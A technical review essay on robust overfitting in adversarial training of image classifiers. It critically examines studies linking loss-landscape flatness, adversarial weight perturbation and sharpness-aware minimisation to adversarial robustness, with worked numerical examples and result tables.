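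The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that is most robust on held-out images. The checkpoint that Rice and colleagues chose using 1,000 held-out training images had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. Early stopping also changed how researchers saw progress in the field. With it, plain adversarial training reached 57.7%, above the 56.6% reported for TRADES with the same network design and attack. TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on unmodified and attacked images, had looked like a clear advance. Its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end.

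Standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 44.8% with tuned weight decay, 50.9% with mixup (blending pairs of training images and their labels) and 51.2% with cutout (blanking out part of each image). Only extra data clearly helped, with the best checkpoint reaching 59.8% when training included 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

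Early stopping doesn't explain why robustness declines. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, looked for the reason in the shape of the robust loss. After 200 epochs, their PreActResNet-18 correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. The robust loss was flat around the weights until the best epoch, then became sharper as the gap between training and test accuracy grew.

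Sharpness might matter because training and test images define slightly different loss surfaces, so their minima are in slightly different places. Suppose the training loss is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ and the test loss is $\tfrac12\lambda(w-0.1)^2$. Training ends at $w=0$, where the test loss is 0.01 if $\lambda=2$ but 1 if $\lambda=200$.

### Measuring flatness

Stutz and colleagues define two measures of how much the robust loss rises when the weights change by $\nu$:

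$$F_{\text{avg}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[L_{\text{rob}}(w+\nu)\right] - L_{\text{rob}}(w), \qquad F_{\text{worst}}(w) = \max_\nu L_{\text{rob}}(w+\nu) - L_{\text{rob}}(w).$$

Average-case flatness uses random changes to the weights, and worst-case flatness uses the most harmful change. Both measures limit the change in each layer to a fraction $\xi$ of the length of that layer's weight vector. For both, a higher number means a sharper minimum.

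The two measures can differ enormously. Imagine 1,000 weight directions, with curvature 1,000 in one of them and 0 in the rest. A step of length 0.1 in the steep direction raises the loss by 5, but a step of the same length in a random direction raises it by only 0.005 on average. Stutz and colleagues therefore used $\xi = 0.5$ for random changes and $\xi = 0.00075$ for worst-case ones. In their baseline network, changing every layer by up to half its length at random raised the robust loss by 1.21. Changing every layer by less than a thousandth of its length in the worst direction raised it by 6.48. (They searched for a separate worst change for each batch of images, so no single change to the weights need do this much damage to the whole test set.)

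Both measures require a new attack at $w+\nu$, because reusing the old attack makes a minimum look flatter than it is. For example, a linear classifier might have one weight of 1 and 1,000 weights of 0.1, with a higher score favouring the right class. If the attacker may change each input by up to 0.5, the best attack subtracts 0.5 from every input and lowers the score by 50.5. After a change in the weights that flips the sign of half the small ones, a new attack still lowers the score by 50.5. The old attack lowers it by only 0.5, because its effects through the flipped and unflipped small weights cancel.

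Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, moved the weights of an adversarially trained network by equal distances in opposite directions and attacked the same images at both points. Along a random direction, the two attacks were nearly identical and the robust error didn't change, but along the Hessian's top eigenvector, the attacks differed greatly and the error rose steeply. Attacks computed before the weights move are thus least reliable when the weights move in the sharpest directions.

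In Stutz and colleagues' baseline run, both measures rose with the robust test loss once overfitting began. Across all their networks, the robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case measure but only 0.54 with the worst-case measure. The top Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness.

Part of the 0.85 may only reflect how confident the networks are. Consider an attacked image with two possible classes, where the wrong class's logit is 2 higher than the right one's. A change in the weights that increases this difference to 3 raises the loss by 0.92, from 2.13 to 3.05. If all the logits are doubled, the loss rises by 1.98, from 4.02 to 6.00. The network with doubled logits makes the same decisions, but it has a higher robust loss and a sharper minimum. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases has this effect, and per-layer limits don't correct for it, because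 the permitted changes to that layer double too.

### Training against the worst weight change

Wu and colleagues also tried to make the minimum flatter directly. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), minimises

$$\max_{\|v^{(l)}\| \le \gamma \|w^{(l)}\|} L_{\text{rob}}(w+v),$$

where the limit applies to every layer $l$ and $\gamma$ is usually between 0.001 and 0.01. For each batch, it works as follows.

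1. Attack the images with ten-step PGD at the current weights $w$.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on these attacked images with respect to the weights. Take one step uphill to $w+v$, making the step in each layer proportional to the length of that layer's weights.
3. Calculate the gradient again at $w+v$, then return to $w$ and take an ordinary downhill step with this second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimisation applies the same technique to the standard loss. If $g^{(l)}$ is the gradient for layer $l$, the uphill step raises the loss by about $\gamma \sum_l \|w^{(l)}\|\|g^{(l)}\|$, so AWP in effect penalises large gradients. AWP adds about 8% to the training time.

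On CIFAR-10, AWP with $\gamma = 0.01$ raised a PreActResNet-18's final accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 44.44% to 54.73%. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the best checkpoint improved from 52.79% to 55.39%. AWP therefore helps mostly by preventing the decline, but it also improves on early stopping. The best checkpoints also improved under AutoAttack, though the gain depended on the training method. For a WideResNet-34-10, AWP raised accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. It added only half a point, from 59.53% to 60.05%, to a method that already used extra unlabelled images.

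### Does flatness make networks robust?

AWP makes minima flatter and networks more robust, but this doesn't show that the flatness causes the robustness. Some of Wu and colleagues' other experiments suggest that flatness isn't enough. With $\gamma = 0.02$, AWP produced their flattest minimum and the smallest gap between training and test robust accuracy, but both accuracies were lower. Random weight changes of up to the full length of each layer's weights made the minimum about as flat as AWP did, but reduced test robustness.

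The extreme case is a network whose last layer is all zeros. It assigns every class the same probability, so it is useless as a classifier and its robust loss is 2.30 on any image under any attack. Relative changes to the weights leave the zeros in place, so the minimum is still perfectly flat and the gap is zero.

Wu and colleagues accept that flatness helps only if the network is also robust on the training images. They justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits a network's expected test error using its training error and the average effect of random weight changes. Training with random weight changes targets that average directly, so its failure weakens their argument. The bound is also far too loose. For a network with 11 million weights and random changes with half the norm of the weights, the bound's remaining term is about 84, while the error cannot exceed 1.

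Stutz and colleagues' results for 19 training methods allow a broader comparison. In the table below, flatness is measured at the end of training, and robust test accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | Average-case rise | Attacked training images | Test, final | Test, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| AWP | 0.35 | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
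| Self-supervision | 0.33 | 55.0% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 92.0% | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |

(Self-supervision adds a training task that needs no labels, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat minima.) Across all 19 methods, the rank correlation between the average-case rise in loss and the final robust error is 0.72, so flatter networks generally ended up more robust. But the correlation between the same rise and the robust error after early stopping is −0.08. The flatness of the final network therefore indicates how much a method overfitted but is almost unrelated to the best robustness it reached. Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum, but its early-stopped network was 2.3 points less robust than the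 one from plain adversarial training.

Flatness is more closely related to how well the network has fitted the attacked training images. The rank correlation between the rise in loss and training accuracy under attack is 0.87. The network trained with AWP correctly classified only 56.9% of the attacked training images, compared with 89.3% for plain adversarial training, so AWP may help simply because it stops the network from fitting the training set too closely. Fit and flatness together do not determine robustness either. The networks trained with extra images, with AWP and with self-supervision fitted the training set about equally well and were about equally flat, but their final robust accuracies ranged from 42.9% to 51.1%.

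Weight averaging and label smoothing show even more clearly that flatness and robustness don't always improve together. Stochastic weight averaging uses the mean of the weights from many points in training instead of the last weights. It raised the early-stopped accuracy by 1.6 points and the final accuracy by 2.8, but the average-case rise was slightly higher than for plain adversarial training. Its benefit therefore doesn't seem to come from a flatter minimum, at least by this measure. Label smoothing, which makes the training targets less certain, nearly halved the rise but improved the final accuracy by only 1.6 points, as one would expect if it mostly made the network less confident in its wrong answers.

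A better test of causation would keep the fit constant. One could train some networks with AWP and others with weight decay or data augmentation, stop each at the same accuracy on attacked training images, and compare their test robustness. If the AWP networks were flatter but no more robust, flatness would be a by-product of weaker fitting.

### Does adversarial training sharpen the loss?

Other studies seem to contradict the link between flatness and robustness, since they find that adversarial training makes the loss sharper. The clearest theoretical case is a linear classifier with two classes. If the attacker can change an input $x$ by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$, the robust loss is

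$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x \,+\, \epsilon\|w\|}\right).$$

Moving the weights a small distance $t$ at right angles to $w$ increases their length by about $t^2/(2\|w\|)$, which makes the attack stronger. This adds $p\,\epsilon/\|w\|$ to the curvature of the loss, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class under attack. The standard loss lacks this term because it has $\epsilon = 0$.

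Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, use this term to prove that the loss is sharper when training uses a larger $\epsilon$. Their proof assumes that the same weights minimise the robust loss on every training example separately. This requires

$$\frac{w}{\|w\|} = \frac{y\,x}{\epsilon}$$

for each example, so every input must be exactly as long as the attacker's largest change. The attacker could then reduce every input to zero. A fixed dataset cannot satisfy this condition for two different values of $\epsilon$, so the proof doesn't cover the comparison in the theorem.

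The extra curvature remains without this assumption, and the experiments support the general conclusion. In a linear classifier trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, the top eigenvalues rose almost linearly with the limit. But the sharper minima did not cause ordinary overfitting. At the largest limit, 76.5/255, the classifier's robust accuracy was 95.40% on the training set and 96.64% on the test set. Yamada and colleagues attribute the higher test accuracy to early stopping, but still count the absolute difference as a generalisation gap.

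They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation limits. As the limit rose from 0 to 8/255 and then 16/255, the loss became sharper and the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 5.11 to 12.83 and then 21.95 points. Each network was evaluated under the attack used in its training, so the larger limits also made the task harder.

Liu and colleagues explain why a larger limit makes training harder. When the weights change slightly, the worst attack can switch to a very different image, which makes the gradient jump. They illustrate this with a single input $x = 1$, one weight $\theta$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. With a limit of 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 if $\theta$ is positive and 0.4 if it is negative, so the slope at $\theta = 0$ jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With a limit of 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where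 the classifier ignores its input.

Liu and colleagues found that when real networks were trained with larger limits, training progressed more slowly at the start, gradients stayed larger at the end, and the top Hessian eigenvalues were higher. Raising the limit gradually during training slightly increased a ResNet-18's accuracy under a 100-step attack, from 42.74% to 44.31%. These results concern the difficulty of reducing the robust loss, whereas robust overfitting occurs when training reduces it on the training images but not on test images.

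In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-32 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then continued training with one adversarial copy of each image added. In their plots, the original network had the smoothest loss, and the network trained with FGSM copies had the sharpest. This finding has a different explanation. They generated the copies only once, whereas adversarial training renews them at every step, and their FGSM-trained network had an accuracy of 75.23% under FGSM but only 12.11% under PGD.

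Wu and colleagues attribute the sharper loss to the plots, which also used attacks generated in advance. Such attacks do make the plots unreliable, but they make a minimum look flatter, so they can't easily explain why the loss looked sharper. The training procedure is a more likely reason, and Prabhu and colleagues warn that it may have affected the result. They also judged sharpness only by eye.

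The studies differ in which surfaces and which networks they compare. ("Filter-scaled" plots move each filter's weights by an amount proportional to their length.)

| Study | Loss | Networks compared | Control for weight scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Robust loss at each network's own limit | Different limits | None for the eigenvalues |
| Yamada and colleagues | Robust loss at each network's own limit | Different limits | Filter-scaled plots, none for the eigenvalues |
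| Prabhu and colleagues | Loss on attacks generated in advance | Ordinary training and added adversarial copies | Filter-scaled plots |
| Wu and colleagues | Robust loss at one limit | Different epochs and methods | Filter-scaled plots |
| Stutz and colleagues | Robust loss at one limit | Different epochs and methods | Per-layer limits |

Liu and colleagues divided their eigenvalues by the typical size of the loss, but this doesn't correct for the size of the weights. Yamada and colleagues did not rescale theirs, though they checked that the length of the weights changed little.

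The main results are therefore compatible. Raising the limit gives a different robust loss surface, which tends to be more curved. On the surface for a fixed limit, networks that have overfitted less tend to be at flatter points. To connect the two findings, one would train networks at several limits and measure them all on the same surface, with the same relative weight changes. Stutz and colleagues report one such case, a network trained at 9/255 instead of 8/255. Its final robust accuracy was 1.9 points higher. Its average-case rise was slightly larger (1.33 against 1.21) but its worst-case rise was slightly smaller (5.84 against 6.48), so the comparison is largely inconclusive.

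### Memorising the training images

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, explain robust overfitting without appealing to flatness. They first describe a classifier that memorises the training set. The classifier returns a training image's label for any input within the attack limit of that image, and uses an ordinary, non-robust classifier for all other inputs. This roughly matches the pattern seen in robust overfitting, because the classifier is perfectly robust on the training set and accurate on new unmodified images, but an attacker can still fool it on new images.

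Such a classifier can also be much smaller than a robust one. With $N$ training images of $D$ numbers each, a ReLU network needs about $ND$ weights to memorise the images, up to logarithmic factors, in addition to the weights of the ordinary classifier. For some data distributions, the number of weights needed for robustness on new images grows exponentially with $D$. These results show that such networks can exist, but not that training finds them. For CIFAR-10, $ND$ is about 154 million, while a PreActResNet-18 has only about 11 million weights and still overfits, so real networks must fit the training images with fewer weights than this.

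Li and Li then study training itself in a simplified model. Each image consists of several patches. One contains a signal of strength $\alpha$ that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise that differs from image to image. The attacker can change only the signal patch and can remove almost all of the signal, but some always remains, so a network that responded only to the signal would be robust.

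They prove that adversarial training of a two-layer network with the activation $\max(0,z)^q$, for odd $q \ge 3$, finds a different solution. Suppose $\alpha = 10$, $q = 3$ and the attacker reduces the signal to 0.1. The cube of the signal falls from 1,000 to 0.001, so the network learns very little about the signal from attacked images. At first, the network learns enough of the signal to classify unmodified images. After that, the easiest way to reduce the loss on attacked training images is to learn the noise in each one, which the attacker can't change. On a new attacked image, the signal is too weak and the noise is unfamiliar, so the robust error is close to 50% or higher. The network memorises noise that was already in the training images, not the attacker's changes.

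In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network correctly classified every attacked training example, 98.5% of unmodified test examples and 17.5% of attacked test examples. However, Li and Li set both the signal strength and the attack limit to 10, so the attacker could remove the signal completely and no classifier could have done better than chance on attacked test examples. A limit slightly below 10 would have tested the theorem better, because a robust solution would have existed and the simulation could have shown whether the network found it.

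The theory also makes the restrictive assumption that the attacker does not change the noise. In real images, the attacker can change every pixel, including whatever the network uses to recognise individual training images. Li and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10 show that large networks can still fit the training images despite this. A narrow WideResNet-34 reached 64.19% robust training accuracy, and one ten times as wide reached 99.57%.

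Memorisation could explain why sharpness and overfitting appear together. A network that depends on details of individual training images may need more precisely adjusted weights, so random changes to those weights would do more damage. The 0.87 correlation between sharpness and the fit to attacked training images is consistent with this, although Li and Li did not measure flatness. Memorisation would also explain why extra data helps, because a network can't memorise 500,000 more images as easily. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* found that networks lose features common to several classes during robust overfitting, which also fits this explanation. Subspace Adversarial Training may help for a similar reason, since 120 adjustable numbers leave little room to memorise 50,000 images.

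Li and Li's simplified model would be a good way to test this, because one can separately measure the network's responses to the signal and to the noise in each training example. One could train it with and without AWP, using an attack limit just below the signal strength. If memorisation is the link, AWP should improve robustness only when it reduces the response to the noise. If AWP improved robustness while the network still memorised the noise, flatness would have a benefit separate from reducing memorisation.

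## Whether flatness in the weights protects against changed inputs

Flatness might itself make a network robust. This idea goes further than the link between flatness and robust overfitting, which concerns how well robustness carries over from training images to new ones. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so if the loss barely rises when the weights change a little, perhaps it also barely rises when the input changes a little. A flat minimum of the standard loss would then give some robustness without adversarial training.

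### Turning an input change into a weight change

Suppose the first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Adding $\delta$ to the input then has exactly the same effect on the network as leaving the input alone and changing the weights:

$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)x.$$

The equation holds because $x^\top x = \|x\|^2$. The length of the weight change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$, which is at most $\|\delta\|/\|x\|$ times the length of $W$. For an image with 3,072 pixel values of root-mean-square 0.5 and an attack limit of 8/255, $\|\delta\|/\|x\|$ is $0.031/0.5$, or about 6%. Randomly adding or subtracting 8/255 at each pixel typically corresponds to a weight change of about 0.1% of the length of $W$.

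So if no change of up to 6% in the first layer's weights raised the loss on this image much, no attack within the limit could either. Real networks are rarely that flat. In Stutz and colleagues' baseline, a worst-case weight change of less than 0.1% in every layer raised the robust loss steeply.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, use a similar identity for later layers. They split a network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns the input into a list of features, and a layer $w$ that acts on those features. For any matrix $A$,

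$$w\left(\phi(x) + A\phi(x)\right) = (w + wA)\,\phi(x).$$

Petzka and colleagues wanted to explain why flat minima often do well on new, unmodified data. They assume that small changes in the features don't change the correct label, and they point out that the definition of adversarial examples relies on the same assumption.

The step from these identities to robustness fails because an attacker chooses a new $\delta$ for each image, whereas the flatness of the average loss concerns one weight change that all images share. The weight change that imitates an attack on $x$ moves the first layer's output for another image $x'$ by

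$$W\delta\,\frac{x \cdot x'}{\|x\|^2}.$$

If the two images are orthogonal, this is zero. Take 1,000 orthogonal images of equal length, each of which an attacker can fool with a change worth 6% of the weights. Imitating one of the attacks might raise the loss on that image by 5, but it raises the average by only 0.005. Imitating all 1,000 at once takes a weight change $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times as long, about twice the length of $W$ itself. A shared change of 6% can give each image only a thirty-second of its own attack, so the average loss can look fairly flat even when every image is vulnerable. (The exception is an attack that adds the same $\delta$ to every image. It is equivalent to changing the first layer's biases by $W\delta$, which is a single shared change.)

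In a convolutional network, most attacks on even a single image do not correspond to any change in the first layer's filters. A first layer with 64 filters of 27 weights has 1,728 weights and applies the same filters at every position, while an attacker can change each of the image's 3,072 pixel values independently.

### Does sharpness-aware minimisation make networks robust?

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights at which the standard loss stays low even after a harmful change to the weights. It minimises

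$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|v\| \le \rho} \ell(w+v; x, y)\right],$$

where $\rho$ limits the length of the weight change. SAM follows the same procedure as adversarial weight perturbation, but with the standard loss. The uphill step is $v = \rho\, g/\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient for the current batch. Each update takes two gradient calculations instead of one.

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, claim that sharpness-aware minimization gives adversarial robustness as a side effect. They compare changing the input by $\delta$, which gives $Wx + W\delta$, with changing the weights by $V$, which gives $Wx + Vx$. In both cases, the later layers receive slightly different features and must tolerate the difference. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial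 Training*, develop this comparison into what they call a duality between the two training methods.

The gradients give a more precise version of the argument. Let $h$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. For a single image, the gradient with respect to the weights is $hx^\top$, and the gradient with respect to the image is $W^\top h$. It follows that

$$\|\nabla_x \ell\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W \ell\|.$$

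SAM approximately adds $\rho$ times the length of the weight gradient to the loss, so it also pushes down this limit on the input gradient. But the formula for SAM gives each image its own weight change, while the algorithm uses one per batch. The gradients of different images can cancel within a batch, so the batch gradient can be short even when the loss on every image is steep.

Both papers also analyse a toy problem with two classes, $y = \pm 1$. The first input equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and small attacks can't change its sign. The other $n$ inputs are random with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, so each is only weakly informative, and an attacker can reverse that information by shifting them a little. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the robust input and weight 1 to each of the others. The best choice for ordinary training is

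$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2\eta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Adversarial training with limit $\epsilon$ replaces $\eta$ with $\eta-\epsilon$. With $p = 0.95$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this doubles the weight on the robust input from 14.7 to 29.4. Wei and colleagues calculate that SAM multiplies the original weight by about $1 + \tfrac23\rho^2$, an increase of less than 0.2% when $\rho = 0.05$. They conclude that SAM needs much larger perturbations than adversarial training to have the same effect.

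Even this overstates SAM's effect. The proof by Wei and colleagues replaces a factor $e^{-w^2/2n}$ with $e^{-w^2}$ partway through. With the correct factor, SAM multiplies the weight $w_1$ by about $1 + \rho^2/(3n)$. If $n = 100$, doubling $w_1$ would take a perturbation of about 17, which is larger than the weight and far outside the range where the approximation holds. In theory, SAM's effect is still in the right direction, but it is almost negligible when there are many weak inputs.

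The experiments show a larger effect. Wei and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten-step PGD at limits of 1/255 and 2/255, far below the usual 8/255. (A Euclidean limit bounds the length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel value.)

| CIFAR-10 training | Unmodified | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
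| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial, limit 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% |

SAM clearly beats standard training at a perturbation limit of 1/255, but it loses most of that advantage at 2/255. Robust accuracy can't rise as the limit grows, so the best SAM network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 15.6%.

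Wei and colleagues acknowledge that SAM is much less robust than adversarial training, but recommend it as a substitute that needs less computation when accuracy on unmodified images must not fall. The fourth row weakens this recommendation considerably. Adversarial training with a very small limit lost only 0.1 points of ordinary accuracy compared with standard training, yet it was more robust than SAM by 26 points at 1/255 and 46 points at 2/255. SAM's computational advantage also depends on the comparison with ten-step adversarial training. One-step adversarial training needs two gradient calculations per batch, the same as SAM.

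A ten-step PGD attack could have made SAM look more robust than it is, so Zhang and colleagues also used AutoAttack. They limited the Euclidean norm of each perturbation to 32/255. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a norm about 14 times as large.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unmodified | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
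| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |

SAM therefore does improve robustness to very small attacks, but by less than the paper's opening comparison suggests. That comparison is between 25.4% for SAM on CIFAR-100 and 3.4% for a network trained with Adam, but SGD without SAM already reaches 11.4%. Adversarial training at 1/255 reached 58.6% on the same test and 72.1% accuracy on unmodified images. Choosing between SAM and adversarial training on CIFAR-100 thus involves a trade-off, since SAM is 6.6 points more accurate on unmodified images but less than half as robust.

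The benefit also varies with the network. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM improved the PreActResNet-18 by 11.9 points on CIFAR-10, but a WideResNet by only 2.4 points and a vision transformer by 2.9. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.5% to 10.3%, while adversarial training at 8/255 reached 27.7%. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, to classify film reviews. SAM lowered the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

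The toy model and the accuracy figures don't show that flatness is what improves robustness, because neither separates a flatter loss from SAM's other effects, such as smaller input gradients.

### A sharpness measure for individual inputs

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the problem of shared weight changes by measuring flatness separately at each input. They published the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their measure, relative sharpness, is a simplified form of one that Petzka and colleagues introduced. It covers only the last weight matrix $w$, which turns the features $\phi(x)$ from the penultimate layer into logits:

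$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\, \text{Tr}(H).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to $w$, and its trace $\text{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of its eigenvalues. Because of the factor $\|w\|^2$, doubling all the features and halving $w$ leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. Rescaling individual features by different amounts can still change the simplified measure.

For the cross-entropy loss, $\kappa$ has a simple closed form. If the network gives class $j$ the probability $p_j$, the Hessian with respect to the logits is $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\text{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its trace is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so passing from logits to weights multiplies the trace by $\|\phi(x)\|^2$:

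$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\, \|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

This formula does not include the true label. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, and about 0.002 when it gives one of them 0.999. If the features and weights have the same length, the confident prediction therefore looks about 250 times flatter than the undecided one, whether it is right (a loss of 0.001) or wrong (a loss of 6.9).

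Scaling up $w$ can also make $\kappa$ arbitrarily small without changing any prediction, so every adversarial example still works. Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 2, and let $\|w\|\|\phi(x)\| = 2$. Then $\kappa$ is 0.84. Doubling $w$ doubles the difference and lowers $\kappa$ to 0.57, even though $\|w\|^2$ is four times as large. Multiplying $w$ by 10 instead lowers $\kappa$ to 0.0000016.

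### A local guarantee

Walter and colleagues then derive a limit on how much an attack can raise the loss. Their argument has three steps.

1. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $t$ moves the features by at most $Lt$, and that the features have length at least $r$. The features of the attacked input can then be written as $\phi(x) + \Delta A\phi(x)$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection and $\Delta$ is at most $Lt/r$.
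2. By the identity of Petzka and colleagues, this has the same effect as changing the last weight matrix from $w$ to $w + \Delta wA$.
3. The loss after this weight change equals the loss before it, plus a slope term, a curvature term and a remainder. The slope term is zero at a minimum, and $\kappa$ limits the curvature term.

For inputs of length at most 1, $k$ classes and $m$ features, they obtain

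$$\text{rise in loss} \le \frac{L^2t^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{kmL^6t^3}{24r^3}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network gets flatter, but the second does not depend on flatness. Even if $\kappa$ is zero, the upper limit on the loss grows with the cube of the distance, so the guarantee covers only a small region around the input. In this sense, flatness gives local but not global robustness.

That region can be very small. With 10 classes, 512 features, $L = 10$ and $r = 1$, the bound guarantees that the loss rises by no more than 2.3 within a distance of 0.0022 when $\kappa = 0$. On the same scale, an 8/255 attack on the image in the earlier example has length 0.063. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

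The bound also has two gaps. Training minimises the average loss, so the slope term may not be zero for an individual input. The remainder in the 2025 preprint is missing a factor of $\|w\|^3$, because the weight change has length up to $\Delta\|w\|$, not $\Delta$.

A network with one feature, $\phi(x) = x$, shows that the second gap matters. Let the inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$ and the two logits be $10x$ and $-10x$. At $x = 1$, the network classifies the input correctly with probability close to 1, the slope of the loss is nearly zero, and $\kappa$ is less than a millionth. Moving the input to $-1$, a step of length 2, raises the loss by 20, but the formula allows a rise of only 0.67. Restoring the missing factor repairs the bound in this example, and the conclusion that flatness protects only locally still holds. But the protected region then shrinks as the weights grow, so making a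 network flatter by scaling up its weights can't extend the guarantee indefinitely.

### Scaling the last layer

Walter and colleagues tested their theory with this kind of scaling. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, multiplied its last weight matrix by factors from 0.25 to 50, and measured the loss along the path of a weak attack. The attack took 25 steps of Euclidean length 0.001 and left the original network with 90.33% accuracy. With larger factors, the loss typically rose less. At a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant along the path until it rose sharply, at a distance that varied from image to image. Images with lower sharpness at the start tended to have wider flat regions, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

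The shape of the cross-entropy loss explains this pattern. Suppose the correct class's logit starts 2 above the other class's, and the attack steadily lowers this lead. The loss is 0.31 when the lead is 1, and 1.31 when it is $-1$. Multiplying the logits by 50 changes the loss at these two inputs to almost 0 and about 50. Scaling therefore flattens the loss where the prediction is correct and steepens it where the prediction is wrong. The prediction still changes where the lead is zero, so the attack must change the input by the same amount as before.

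Flattening can, however, make an attack fail. In a separate test with ten-step PGD at 8/255, the original network's accuracy was 0%. Multiplying the last layer by 100 raised it to 93%, the same as on unmodified images. But adversarial images generated on the original network had a 100% success rate against every scaled network, so Walter and colleagues do not count the scaled networks as robust.

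They attribute PGD's failure to the lack of curvature, but PGD needs a slope, not curvature. Here the slope has vanished because the logits are so large, which is the problem Croce and Hein had described.

### Attacks that end in flat regions

In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) measured how sharpness changes during a standard attack. They trained four network designs without adversarial training and attacked each with ten-step PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, relative sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising before levelling off. On CIFAR-100, the unmodified images were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a very flat one. They call these flat regions, where the network's answers are still wrong, the uncanny valley.

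The closed form largely predicts this. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the true class from 0.999 to 0.5 and then to 0.001. The confidence factor goes from 0.002 to 0.5 and back to 0.002. Any path from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one must pass through a point where the network is undecided, and PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed. Only a large change in the length of the features could mask the resulting peak. The experiments also show that PGD reaches such confident errors within 8/255. In the run plotted in the 2025 paper, the loss came close to 40, which means the network gave the true class a probability of roughly $10^{-17}$.

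These results show that low curvature at an input does not mean the network is right about it. Walter and colleagues also trained a simple threshold on sharpness to tell adversarial images from unmodified ones, and it was right 92% of the time. This result is preliminary, and the test would probably fail against an attacker who knew about it, because the attacker could stop soon after the prediction changes, before the network's confidence becomes suspiciously high.

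Calling the valley "flat" is misleading, however, because its curvature is low but its slope is not. Let $z$ be the lead of the correct class, so that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. The curvature is 0.00005 both at $z = 10$, where the prediction is confidently right, and at $z = -10$, where it is confidently wrong. The slope is almost zero at $z = 10$ but almost exactly $-1$ at $z = -10$. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in the valley, but this is not true for the true class's loss, which is the one the attack raises.

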